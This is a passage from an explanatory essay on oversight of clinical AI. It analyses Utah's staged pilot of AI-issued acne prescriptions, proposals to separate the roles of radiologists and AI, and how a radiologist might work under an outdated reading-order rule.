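2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Other accounts differ on the details. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the final sample is monthly and covers at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, a pilot must show at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and the AI must not have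 missed any case that it should have refused to handle.

Nolla's evidence comes mainly from earlier tests. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) cites the company's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. Neither the office's published answers nor these reports explain why the stages should end at 100 and 500 patients.

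A hundred patients are enough to find common problems but far too few to find rare ones. If the true agreement rate were only 90%, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% by luck. But if the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 patients, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 and a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500. In the last stage, a 10% sample would include only about one in ten mistakes, so the state would depend on patients to report the rest.

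The agreement rate may also make the AI look better than it is. Physicians see the AI's prescription before deciding whether to approve it, and this AI-first workflow could anchor them on the AI's choice. To test for this, physicians could write their own prescription before seeing the AI's for a random share of patients. Data on whether patients' skin improved would be better evidence still, because a physician and an AI can agree on a treatment that doesn't work.

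The small numbers may be tolerable for acne creams, because a wrong choice will usually irritate the skin or fail to help, and patients can reach a clinician at any hour. They would be indefensible for screening mammograms, because at a rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the first 500 women would include only about three with cancer.

The pilot provides some protection that simply repealing the rule would not. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the waiver to 12 months and to the services in Nolla's proposal. It also forbids the company to exclude liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement can't settle the federal questions, though. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the system is a medical device that needed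 FDA permission before the pilot began.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

In an editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue that radiologists and AI should stop doing the same task together, an arrangement the usual debate takes for granted. Rajpurkar told *Radiology Today* that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes ignore it when it is right, so the combination often does worse than expected.

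RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three models for dividing work between AI and radiologists. In the "AI-first" model, software prepares the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the "doctor-first" model, the radiologist begins the diagnosis, and the software helps with tasks such as writing the report and suggesting follow-up. In the "case allocation" model, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. A hospital could switch between models, for example by using AI first for chest X-rays overnight and doctor first when teaching trainees.

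These names can be misleading. In the first two models, the AI doesn't give a second opinion on the images, so a study of second-reader software wouldn't test them. Case allocation is a form of AI triage and would conflict directly with the rule in our example.

Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to keep the roles of clinicians and AI apart fits the evidence that people often handle AI advice badly, and the triage results give some support to case allocation. But MASAI's radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images they read, so the trial's success doesn't show that separating the roles is better. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. They also want a new way of certifying AI for clinical use, perhaps through independent bodies, because they think judging workflows goes beyond the FDA's usual role.

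There is still a case for requiring a human first reading of every image. It guarantees that someone has looked, keeps one faulty program from determining the result for thousands of people, and produces a continuous record of how well radiologists do without the software. *Beyond autonomy*, an argument for AI "teammates" over AI doctors, warns about clinicians' reliance on AI, citing a 2024 study in which experts deferred to the machine even when their initial judgment had been correct. That finding weakens the case for order rules as much as it strengthens it, since a correct first judgment didn't protect those experts.

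A programme could get part of the same record by having radiologists read a random sample of mammograms before seeing any AI output. But a 5% sample of our programme's 100,000 mammograms would include only about 30 cancers a year, too few to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity, so the programme would also need test sets with many known cancers. Sampling and testing would still take much less time than reading every mammogram that way, which makes a permanent rule for all cases hard to defend if triage finds more disease.

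### Working under an outdated rule

A radiologist who thinks the programme's rule is out of date can't introduce triage on her own, because someone has to decide for the whole programme which mammograms go unread. She can find out where the rule comes from and who can change it. A hospital committee might revise a local policy within months, while a rule in a statute or ordinance binds her until the legislature or ministry changes it.

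Meanwhile she should do the first reading properly. Rushing it to see the AI's marks sooner would spoil the data that might justify changing the rule. She can report how much time the rule takes and which cancers the software found after she had cleared the images. She can also offer her site for an approved study, or ask the manufacturer and the programme to apply for a waiver.

The rule may already allow some of the benefit of another order. If it requires a human reading but doesn't set when each mammogram is read, staff could move high-scoring mammograms forward. They would need to mix in other mammograms so that a place in the queue didn't reveal the score. The radiologist can also look again after the software's alert, or ask a colleague to.

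An emergency can justify departing from the required order. If software flags a possible brain bleed and following the order would delay treatment, the clinician should act on the alert, check the scan as soon as possible, and record why she departed from the rule. A trial showing that another order works better on average doesn't justify the same departure at a routine screening session.
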